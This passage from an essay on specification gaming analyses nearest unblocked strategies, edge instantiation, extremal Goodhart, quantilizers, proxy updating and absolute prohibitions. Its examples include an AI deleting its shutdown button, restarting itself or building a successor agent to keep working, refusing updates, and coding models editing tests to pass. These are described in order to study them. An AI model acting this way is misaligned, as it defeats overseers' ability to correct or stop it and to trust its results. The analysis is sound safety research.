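Arbital links the failures by arguing that banning one extreme solution tends to produce another. *Patch resistance* describes the best solution as "moving to a new weird extreme" after each correction to the goal. The correction doesn't change the search, and the goal still leaves out most of what people value, so there is no reason for the next maximum to be an ordinary solution.

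The entry traces this to two different causes. In one example, an AI deletes the code for its shutdown button because it can achieve more if it keeps running. When the programmers penalize that, it writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, it builds another agent to carry on its work. These substitutes are close to one another because they all keep the AI's work going, and almost any goal would give the AI a reason to do that.

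The other example concerns a goal that is too simple. An AI told to increase smiling proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. The programmers redefine the goal in terms of the brain states that used to cause smiles, and the AI proposes heroin and then the body's own opiates, much as in the happiness example. When the programmers require events that naturally cause happiness, it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. The pins and the simulated world are very different proposals, but both score well and leave out what the programmers meant.

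The recommender from the earlier sections maximizes advertising revenue A plus engagement quality B. Its objective omits diversity C and well-being D, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. Suppose its designers see that diversity has fallen to zero and add a patch that requires C to be at least 5.

| Patch | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
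| None | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| C at least 5 | (6.12, 6.12, 5, 0) | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| C at least 9.5 | (2.21, 2.21, 9.5, 0) | 4.4 | 13.9 |
| C and D at least 5 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |

In the second row, diversity takes up 25 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement quality split the remaining 75 equally, so each gets 37.5, and the square root of 37.5 is about 6.12.

This patch is a large improvement, raising true utility by about three points. Diversity ends at exactly 5, because any more would use budget that could raise the proxy. Requiring a minimum amount of diversity raises that attribute's lower bound, so Theorem 1 still applies and both omitted attributes end at their minimums. The new state therefore passes the ban test and the limit test, and it keeps part of the old harm, because the community still has no well-being.

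The patch has to be roughly the right size. With well-being at zero, the best minimum for diversity is about 5.8, which gives a true utility of 17.3. A minimum above about 9.4 leaves the designers worse off than no patch at all. They can reach the best state only if they protect both attributes and know the right levels.

The harm can't move from diversity to well-being here, because well-being was already at zero before the patch and full optimization leaves no other omitted attribute to sacrifice.

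A patch can move harm from one feature to another if the system optimizes only partly. Suppose the system stops once A + B reaches 10, and its developers built it to cut diversity before well-being. From the original state of (1, 1, 7, 7), it stops at (5, 5, 1, 7). If the developers now require diversity (C) to be at least 5, the system has to take the rest from well-being and stops at (5, 5, 5, 5). The patch protects diversity but lowers well-being from 7 to 5. True utility still rises from 18 to 20, so a patch can be worth having even if it moves a harm.

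Harm can also move when the system chooses among separate options, such as heroin and cocaine, instead of adjusting quantities. If heroin is forbidden, the system switches to cocaine and causes cocaine's harms, including any that heroin doesn't have.

### Why the next best option touches the ban

The diversity level of exactly 5 is one case of a general result. Arbital supports the pattern with examples but doesn't prove it, so the proof here is my own, though it uses standard mathematics.

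It assumes that the feasible set is *convex*, meaning that any point on the straight line between two feasible options is also feasible. It also assumes that the proxy f is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two options scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. A proxy with diminishing returns is concave, and so is a weighted sum.

Let x\* be the old optimum, and suppose the patch forbids x\* and any options that tie with it. Let x′ be the best option still allowed, so f(x\*) > f(x′).

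1. Take a small step from x′ towards x\*. The new point is y = (1 − t)x′ + t x\*, where t is a small positive number. Because the feasible set is convex, y is feasible.
2. Because the proxy is concave, f(y) is at least (1 − t)f(x′) + t f(x\*). This is greater than f(x′), since f(x\*) is.
3. No allowed option scores higher than x′, so the patch must forbid y.
4. This is true however small t is. There are therefore forbidden options as close to x′ as we like, which means that x′ touches the forbidden region.

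In the recommender, moving 1% of the way from (6.12, 6.12, 5, 0) to the old optimum gives about (6.13, 6.13, 4.95, 0). This raises the proxy slightly and puts diversity slightly below the minimum.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the forbidden region, so writing the ban more cleverly doesn't help as long as it excludes the old optimum. The proof does assume that a best allowed option exists. If the designers had required C to be strictly more than 5, there would be no best state, and the system could only keep getting closer to the boundary.

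The result also applies to Dantzig's menus, because a linear program satisfies both assumptions. He didn't record how many bouillon cubes his third menu contained, but it must have been exactly three if the cap of three was the only change and no equally good menu already met the cap.

But an option at the boundary of a ban needn't resemble what the ban removed. When Dantzig took out the vinegar, the next menu was at the boundary because it contained exactly zero vinegar, yet it was very far from the old menu because it was full of bouillon cubes.

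The new optimum also does not have to be the allowed option closest to the old one. Suppose each option (x, y) scores 100 − x² − 100y², so the best option is (0, 0). The designer forbids every option with x strictly between −2 and 2 and y strictly between −1 and 1. The closest allowed options are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which score zero. The system instead chooses (2, 0) or (−2, 0), which are twice as far away but score 96, because the score falls much more slowly as x changes than as y changes.

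If the proxy has several peaks, the new optimum may be far from the banned region. Suppose the options lie along a line. The proxy score is 10 at position 0 and falls by 0.8 points per step on either side, but there is another peak of 9 at position 50. If the designer forbids everything less than one step from 0, the highest-scoring option left is at the edge of the ban, where the score is 9.2. If she forbids everything less than five steps from 0, the score at the edge is only 6, so the system jumps to position 50.

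In a nearest unblocked strategy failure, the new strategy therefore tends to be close to the blocked one, but it isn't always. This tendency is strongest when similar options have similar scores and the ban is narrow. A wider ban is more likely to remove the close substitutes, but the optimizer may then choose an option that nobody has examined. The rule changes after Eurisko's first win seem to have had this effect, since most of the second fleet came from a different part of the design space.

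### How an extreme takes a proxy out of its range

Edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart often occur together because pushing one quantity to its limit changes the conditions under which the proxy worked. The LessWrong post *Constructing Goodhart* explains this with a story about Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

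In the post's simplified model, a nail's value depends on its size and strength, and the factory's output depends on how many machines it has and on the shape of its moulds. An extra machine affects value only by producing more nails, so counting nails is a fine way to decide how many machines to order. A smaller mould also produces more nails, but it makes each one smaller, so using the same proxy to choose moulds is harmful. The proxy does harm when the system can raise it by giving up something else that matters.

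This also helps explain why proxies look good at first. If a factory's moulds are so large that its nails are useless, smaller moulds improve both the number and the size. Trade-offs begin once all the improvements that make nothing else worse have been made, and the post argues that most real organizations are already near that point, because nobody objects to such improvements. Even at that point, making more nails may help for a while if the factory has been making too few. The recommender started in a similar position, with so much diversity and well-being that giving some up was worthwhile at first.

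Reaching an extreme does no damage, though, if the proxy still works there. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, an earlier version of Garrabrant's taxonomy that its author now considers out of date, gives a simple example. The proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. The true value equals the proxy, except at 1,000, where it is 0. The correlation between them is above 0.99, but a search for the highest proxy finds the single exception. If the numbers stopped at 999, the same search would still end at the limit, but it would find the best possible value.

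When the best options are corners, even a small error in the proxy can change the result completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that should pursue a terminal goal, which is valuable for its own sake, but can also stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the terminal one. Reaching the terminal goal earns a very large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy mistakenly gives the instrumental goal even a small reward, the agent can average M/20 by staying there, which is more than it gets by going on. The optimum then moves to a different corner of the set of possible policies, where the agent is at the instrumental goal with probability one.

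This resembles the switch from flour to potatoes when the price of flour rises past a certain point. It passes the limit test without any ban. The error in the reward is slight, so someone who compared the two reward functions state by state might think the proxy is excellent.

A patch can also lead to extremal Goodhart. Designers check a proxy on the options they expect the system to use. If they forbid those options, the search moves to others on which nobody may have checked the proxy. The helpline director, for instance, had no data on callers transferred to a recording.

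### Is edge instantiation a kind of extremal Goodhart?

Edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart could be treated as one failure, because many of the best-known examples are both. Yudkowsky used the tiny smiley faces to illustrate edge instantiation, and *Goodhart's Curse* later used them to illustrate how optimizing a proxy finds the places where it exceeds true value. Smiles can be good evidence of happiness and still be a terrible thing to maximize. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps a tiny fraction of the number possible, while producing the most smiles possible would involve no happiness at all.

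One could also argue that an omitted attribute is always a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, because the designer's model of her goal is too simple and the omission matters only once the search moves far enough. Every failure covered by Theorem 1 would then be extremal Goodhart.

I think this stretches the term too far. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a relationship that is approximately accurate in the region where somebody observed it. The prison governor's menu has no such region. Neither does a recommender that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), because every trade that raises revenue and engagement quality there lowers true utility from the first step. Extremal Goodhart also occurs without an extreme solution, as it does with the three responses. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* lists edge instantiation as a related concept rather than as one of its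 levels, which seems closer to the truth.

The label affects what a designer looks for. A designer who treats every extreme as extremal Goodhart may trust a proxy because it has a good record in its usual range. But the recommender can reduce diversity and well-being even while its proxy is still rising with true utility, so she would also need to list what the proxy omits and monitor those quantities directly.

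### Failures that nobody misunderstood

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead classifies Goodhart problems by the mistake behind them. Mateusz argues that they all come from misunderstanding how an intervention affects the thing one wants. The mistake can be about which variables affect which, the form of the relationship, or the distribution of chance events. He also separates beliefs that were wrong from the start, beliefs that became outdated as the world changed, and beliefs that the intervention itself made false.

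The helpline director, for example, was wrong about the form of the relationship between calls and repairs. A developer who assumes that a reward model's errors are light-tailed when they are heavy-tailed is wrong about the probability of large errors. Mateusz's own example is an organization that plans for moderately severe accidents and is unprepared for the worst ones.

This scheme helps identify what a designer should have learned. But it has no separate category for edge instantiation, because several of these mistakes can lead to an extreme solution. It also leaves out some nearest unblocked strategies. Mateusz counts a result as a Goodhart failure only if it falls short of what people expected and they then see that they should have acted differently. Regulators had expected the switch to bisphenol S, so it wasn't a Goodhart failure by this definition, even though cashiers still handled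 a chemical that was probably harmful.

An agent adopts a nearest unblocked strategy when a ban rules out the strategy it preferred and it turns to the closest one still allowed. This can happen even if everyone involved understands the situation perfectly, whereas extremal Goodhart requires someone to have relied on a relationship that then failed.

### Is a loophole-seeking system an adversary?

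A system that keeps finding new loopholes can look as if it is working against its designers. Whether this counts as adversarial Goodhart depends on whose definition we use.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the intended outcome. This definition covers most of the cases in the table and doesn't depend on motive. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) does distinguish motives, calling a failure naive if it results from an honest attempt to optimize the proxy, and adversarial if an agent deliberately exploits the proxy to pursue another goal that conflicts with the intended one.

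By that standard, the AI that moves from heroin to cocaine isn't an adversary, because it is only maximizing its score. *Goodhart's Curse* makes the same point about a genie that twists wishes. The genie needn't be evil or want to frustrate anyone, because even a neutral search for very high scores is likely to end where the score is wrong.

Manheim and Garrabrant use a broader definition that includes "cobra effects", in which the person in charge gives an agent an incentive to raise a metric and the agent raises it in an unwanted way. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, when British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The breeders were not trying to increase the number of snakes. A coding agent that edits its tests to earn a reward fits the description of a cobra effect fairly well, if we regard training as the incentive.

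Their scheme also allows one failure to have two labels, because an agent's response to an incentive can produce any of the other kinds of Goodhart effect, including the extremal kind. Such a failure is adversarial because of who applied the pressure and extremal because of how the proxy broke. The manufacturers who switched to bisphenol S had their own goal of selling paper, so they can be called adversaries of the regulators in this broad sense, even though no proxy broke.

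The narrower use still matters because an agent with another goal can make the proxy misleading, which a neutral search has no reason to do. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* points out that the agent needs to do this only among the highest-scoring options, since those are the ones that will be selected. In its example, a company rewards a programmer for writing many lines of code. He wants to be paid for doing nothing, so he writes a script that produces useless lines. The line count could remain a good measure for every other programmer, and the company would still reward him.

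None of the coding studies requires treating the model as an adversary in the narrow sense. Editing a test or copying an answer helps a model pass, and its training rewarded passing. Showing that a model was such an adversary would require a case where it gave up some of its score, or chose among equally good exploits, in a way that consistently served some other goal.

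## Which remedies fit which failure

### Searching less hard

The simplest remedy is to search less hard. The recommender's true utility peaks at 20 when revenue and engagement quality both reach 5, so its designers could stop it there. But to find that point they would have to measure diversity and well-being, and if they could do that, they could add both to the proxy instead. Chess programmers manage without a precise measure. Taylor et al. (2016) note that they often limit how far ahead the computer searches, because "challenge the human player, but not too much" is hard to specify as a goal. They can adjust the limit when players complain, but adjusting after the fact doesn't help if a single bad choice would be a disaster.

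The quantilizer is a more exact version of the same idea. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at MIRI, whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer needs a proxy, a fraction q, and a *base distribution* D, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under D add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as under D. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it ends up picking the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under D.

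The expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution:

1. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by q. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) So the quantilizer takes any action a with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q.
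2. Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions.
3. By step 1, this is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a)c(a), which is the base distribution's expected harm.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of actions, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary action. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound also covers harms the designer didn't think of.

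The table applies this to two earlier examples. In the cauldron example, a million plans are equally likely, and the ten with the highest scores flood the workshop. In the example of the language model with three responses, the worst response has the highest score and makes up 2% of ordinary output.

| q | Chance of a flood | Chance of the worst response | Average acceptability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
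| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.00001 | Certain | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer floods the workshop once in a thousand tries, while a maximizer floods it every time. But the quantilizer always gives the worst response, because that response is common enough to fill the whole top 1%. A quantilizer therefore limits edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart only when the bad options are much rarer than q.

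Quantilizing often fails to prevent a nearest unblocked strategy because people already use the close substitute widely. In 2014, about 36% of the thermal paper sold without bisphenol A contained bisphenol S. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chose a developer for this paper, using those market shares as its base distribution. If bisphenol S scored highest, the quantilizer would choose it every time. The bound on the probability of that choice would still hold, but it would be 100 times 36%, which is more than 100%, so it would rule nothing out.

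### How good the guarantee is

If the designer knows only that the base distribution is fairly safe, no method gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Making one action r times as likely as it is under the base distribution could multiply the expected harm by r, because all the harm might come from that action. To keep expected harm within 100 times the base level in every case, the designer must therefore let no action become more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer raises the proxy as far as this limit allows by starting with the highest-scoring actions and multiplying each one's probability by 100 until the total reaches 1.

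A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of Taylor's work, since RLHF's KL penalty already keeps a model close to a safe policy. But the penalty limits only an average, so a policy can still make a single response ten trillion times as likely, as in Kwa and colleagues' argument.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the quantilizer's guarantee holds only if harm is never negative, or at least if the benefits that the proxy omits are limited. For example, suppose the proxy omits a benefit of 100 from half of people's ordinary actions and a harm of 100 from the other half. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks safe, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. If both the benefits and the harms can be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

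Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading proxies. In one, the proxy for a walking robot was how far it leaned forward, and the system that maximized this fell over. In another, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but the proxy was how far right it was, so it stayed on the hill to the right. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

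The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer in all three games. But with the walking robot, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system. The guarantee applied only in the pinball game, and it covers an exact quantilizer, which Carey's networks could only approximate. The experiments are therefore better evidence against maximizing a bad proxy than for choosing a quantilizer over imitation.

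Taylor et al. think the main difficulty is finding a base distribution where a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% solves the task. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the designer needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound on harm rises to a million times the ordinary harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, "until (possibly sudden) failure". In the table, the average acceptability of the response rises, then falls well below its starting value.

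Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. Suppose a disaster requires three actions in a row, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time, independently, and so takes all three about one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately with q = 0.01 might take all three every time. The designer could apply the bound to whole plans instead, but would then need to know how likely people are to carry out each one.

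MIRI argues that a satisficer might build a maximizer, but a quantilizer won't if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. The argument holds under that condition, but a base distribution drawn from the actions of AI engineers wouldn't meet it, because engineers build optimizers all the time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

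Cross and colleagues nevertheless recommend designs such as quantilizers, partly because these systems might be easier to redirect after people discover a mistake in the systems' values. It isn't clear how to build a powerful quantilizer. One participant in a comment thread at the research group Forethought says that how to train one is "an open problem".

### Updating the proxy

A quantilizer leaves the goal unchanged, but the goal can also be corrected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections can guarantee gains in true utility, even though Arbital's argument about nearest unblocked strategies makes correction look hopeless, because each patch leads to another substitute. The proof uses the same model as before and also assumes that true utility is concave, that cost is convex (each further increase in an attribute adds at least as much cost as the last), and that both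 are smooth. The recommender meets these conditions. It starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16.

Proposition 2 is about a system that can keep every omitted attribute at its current value. The designers' proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those values. The proxy therefore equals true utility in every state the system can reach, so the system can't raise one without raising the other.

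This prevents harm, but it may also prevent any gain. If the recommender must keep diversity and well-being at 7, those two attributes use 98 of the 100 budget units. Revenue and engagement quality already use the other two units optimally, so true utility stays at 16. If the designers instead let revenue and diversity vary and fix the other two attributes, the system moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), and true utility rises to 18.

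Specifying what a system should leave alone is hard outside the model. One proposal is to penalize any difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. Taylor et al. apply this to a system that builds a house. The owner's life in the house would count as a difference, so the system might score better by building the house and then keeping him out.

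Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider designers who can step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. In Proposition 3, they state that designers who want the best guaranteed result should switch the system off immediately and gain nothing. Otherwise, it might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the designers can first intervene.

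To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it makes no change larger than its proxy score requires. For example, it can reduce diversity only to free resources for something in the proxy. Under this assumption, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, there is a region around the current state where every efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility (Theorem 3).

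In the recommender's first state, revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivity. If the proxy includes them, an efficient system can only move resources to them from diversity and well-being, so each small unit of budget it moves gains utility at a rate of 0.5 and loses it at a rate of about 0.07. These rates change as the system moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger for short moves.

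In Proposition 4, the designers repeat this step at each interval. They work out which attributes now have the highest sensitivity and put those in the proxy. True utility keeps rising if the system is too slow to leave the safe region between two checks. If the proxy has room for two attributes, the guarantee lasts until the three highest sensitivities are equal.

This can happen before the system reaches the best state. Suppose the recommender makes its gains by cutting only diversity. Revenue, engagement quality and diversity become equal at about 4.1, while well-being is still 7. The designers have to stop there, because a proxy with any two of the three equal attributes would let the system sacrifice the third. True utility is then about 19.4, below the maximum of 20.

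Proposition 5 closes this gap by combining regular updates with a system that keeps omitted attributes constant. The designers always put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy. If they let each round finish, the recommender first trades diversity for revenue, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trades well-being for engagement quality, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5). In general, the process can't settle while two attributes differ in sensitivity, since moving resources between them would raise true utility. Because utility is concave and cost is convex, a state that uses the whole budget and has equal sensitivities is optimal.

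### Why updates can work where patches fail

These results don't contradict Arbital's argument, because they rely on assumptions that its happiness example breaks or leaves open:

- *The world changes slowly.* Theorem 3 covers only short moves, and Proposition 4 needs the designers to react before the system has gone far. Arbital's AI goes from telling jokes to planning to give people heroin in a single upgrade.
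- *The system wastes nothing.* Without this assumption, Proposition 3 applies, and the only safe choice is to switch the system off. Nothing in the happiness example suggests that the AI would avoid needless damage.
- *The designers know what matters most now.* They must be able to compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those they can't put in the proxy. Arbital's programmers only recognize a bad plan once they see it.
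- *The system accepts updates.* Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it must not hinder people from changing its proxy. Arbital's AI eventually becomes able to refuse updates, and Cross and colleagues warn that a maximizer might try to get around a correction.

Arbital's programmers at first correct the goal by penalizing only heroin. Designers who followed Theorem 3 would instead ask what the plan threatened to destroy, such as people's health and control over their own lives, and add that to the goal. Cocaine would then lose points too, even if nobody had thought of it.

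If the assumptions hold, this kind of updating remedies edge instantiation, because an attribute enters the proxy when it becomes scarce, before it reaches its minimum. It can also help with extremal Goodhart if the designers collect new data as the system moves, for example by retraining a reward model on the optimized language model's responses. It can prevent a nearest unblocked strategy only if the designers identify the value that the banned option and its substitutes share.

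### Learning the purpose behind a patch

A system might instead infer that common value from the patches. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the patch "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and the owner adds another patch each time. Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer what they are all meant to prevent. Even the rule about white vases requires some learning of this kind, since the robot has to recognize white vases in different rooms and lighting.

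One reader objected that no sensible person would need so many patches. If a grandfather shouts at a child for breaking a white vase in his shop, the child doesn't conclude that he may break the blue ones. The reader also thought that people who patch real systems know them well enough to write more general rules. Armstrong only meant the vases to illustrate the problem, but the comparison shows that the robot lacks the child's knowledge that the shop sells its vases, that broken ones can't be sold, and that his grandfather would mind.

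Without that background, "don't break vases", "don't break anything fragile" and "don't let the owner find broken vases" all explain the bans on white, blue and red vases equally well. Adding more colours won't distinguish between these rules. The owner needs to add an example with a lamp and one with a vase that the robot broke and hid. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches might even lead an AI to infer that it shouldn't imprison small children, but he worried that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

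Another reader argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and that a rule about all vases is simpler than one about white vases. This helps only when the rule the designer wants is the simpler one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its rewards may be to get the button pressed, even if the people wanted something else.

A more cautious learner would keep every rule that fits and ask when those rules give different answers. Taylor et al. discuss one such method, called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A robot that used it would leave a green vase alone, since all three rules protect vases in plain view, but would ask its owner about a lamp because the rules differ there. As of 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of rules, and their guarantees held only if one rule in the set was correct.

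Language models have much more of the child's background knowledge than the cleaning robot does, because they learn from human writing. The recent coding experiments suggest that this helps only partly, since a general ban on fitting code to the tests worked far better on small puzzles than in large projects. The prompts also stated that rule, so the models didn't have to infer it from narrower bans. A direct test of that inference would ban several specific exploits, leave out a similar one, and compare how often a model used the omitted exploit with and without the bans.

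The most direct remedy for nearest unblocked strategies is for the system to learn the right rule and act on it, since that rule also covers the substitutes. The EU's rule on bisphenols with an official hazard classification similarly extends from one chemical to a group. But a learned rule is a kind of proxy, and a search that goes far enough beyond the examples may find cases where it fails.

### The case for prohibitions

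Even a narrow ban may be better than none. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for absolute prohibitions, which no benefit can outweigh. The penalty in the happiness example isn't absolute. A heroin plan worth 120 points would still score 20 after the 100-point penalty, twice as much as the chores.

Barrington's argument starts from an act that we almost certainly don't want, such as killing millions of innocent people. If an AI wants to do this, either it has correctly worked out that we want it too, or it is misaligned. Suppose the first has a probability of one in a million and the second has a probability of one in a hundred. If we then learn that the AI wants to commit the act, the odds are 10,000 to one that it is misaligned. We should therefore expect a prohibition on the act to improve the AI's behaviour.

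The argument holds only if the prohibition is "sufficiently well-articulated". Barrington's example is an AI that isn't allowed to kill people and instead makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. He also accepts that a system with such duties will be motivated to look for loopholes, so its developers must specify the duties precisely and train the system properly to follow them. The argument is a good reason to ban the worst acts, but we can't infer from it how bad the substitutes will be.

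Loopholes can also arise from the treatment of risk. A ban on every act with any chance of killing someone would rule out driving to the shops, so Barrington proposes calculating the expected violation and rounding it. If one killing counts as −1 and the system rounds to the nearest tenth, a 4% risk counts as zero and a 6% risk counts as −0.1. But when more risk brings large enough benefits, the system can choose an act with a 4.9% risk, just below the point where the ban applies. It might also divide one forbidden act into many with a small risk each. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the system takes more risks, which would close the second loophole.

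One way to build such a system is to pair a maximizer with a separate vetoer that blocks any unacceptably risky act. According to Barrington, the maximizer would learn not to propose acts that the vetoer blocks. But it would learn this from the vetoer's actual decisions, so a harmful act that the vetoer wrongly allows would still be available and might score very well. If developers trained the vetoer only on ordinary proposals, it could fail on strange ones, just as a reward model can.

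### Permitting only listed actions

Because patches fail, Arbital suggests letting an AI use only the kinds of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than any that nobody has banned. When the happiness AI becomes more capable and thinks of cocaine, cocaine is already forbidden. The programmers don't have to foresee it or react in time, so this is a strong remedy for nearest unblocked strategies.

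The list also excludes good new kinds of solutions until the owner approves them. Limiting an AI to its original chores and jokes would prevent it from giving anyone heroin, but also from discovering a treatment for depression. The helpline software could not have tried asking for the router's model number first unless somebody had already approved that script.

A list of allowed kinds of things does not prevent edge instantiation. Dantzig's diet program could choose only from listed foods, but the list didn't limit the number of bouillon cubes. A better list would describe ordinary meals, including their ingredients and quantities.

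Taylor et al. call a description like this a *conservative concept*. They imagine showing an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may make an extremely tiny screwdriver, because that takes few resources and still fits the rule. If it learns the narrowest rule, only the 10,000 original screwdrivers count, and it can't copy any of them exactly enough to make another. The designer wants a rule in between, but Taylor et al. say it isn't yet clear what would count as a reasonable one.

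One proposed remedy is to train the AI to make objects that a second system can't tell apart from the original screwdrivers. This would discourage tiny screwdrivers, but it could also reject a good one because the AI doesn't have the exact shade of paint. Another option is to accept only objects that every plausible rule classifies as screwdrivers. A screwdriver in a new colour might then pass, while a tiny one would fail if some plausible rule required it to turn an ordinary screw. An unusual but useful design might also fail, and somebody would have to examine it before the AI could make it.
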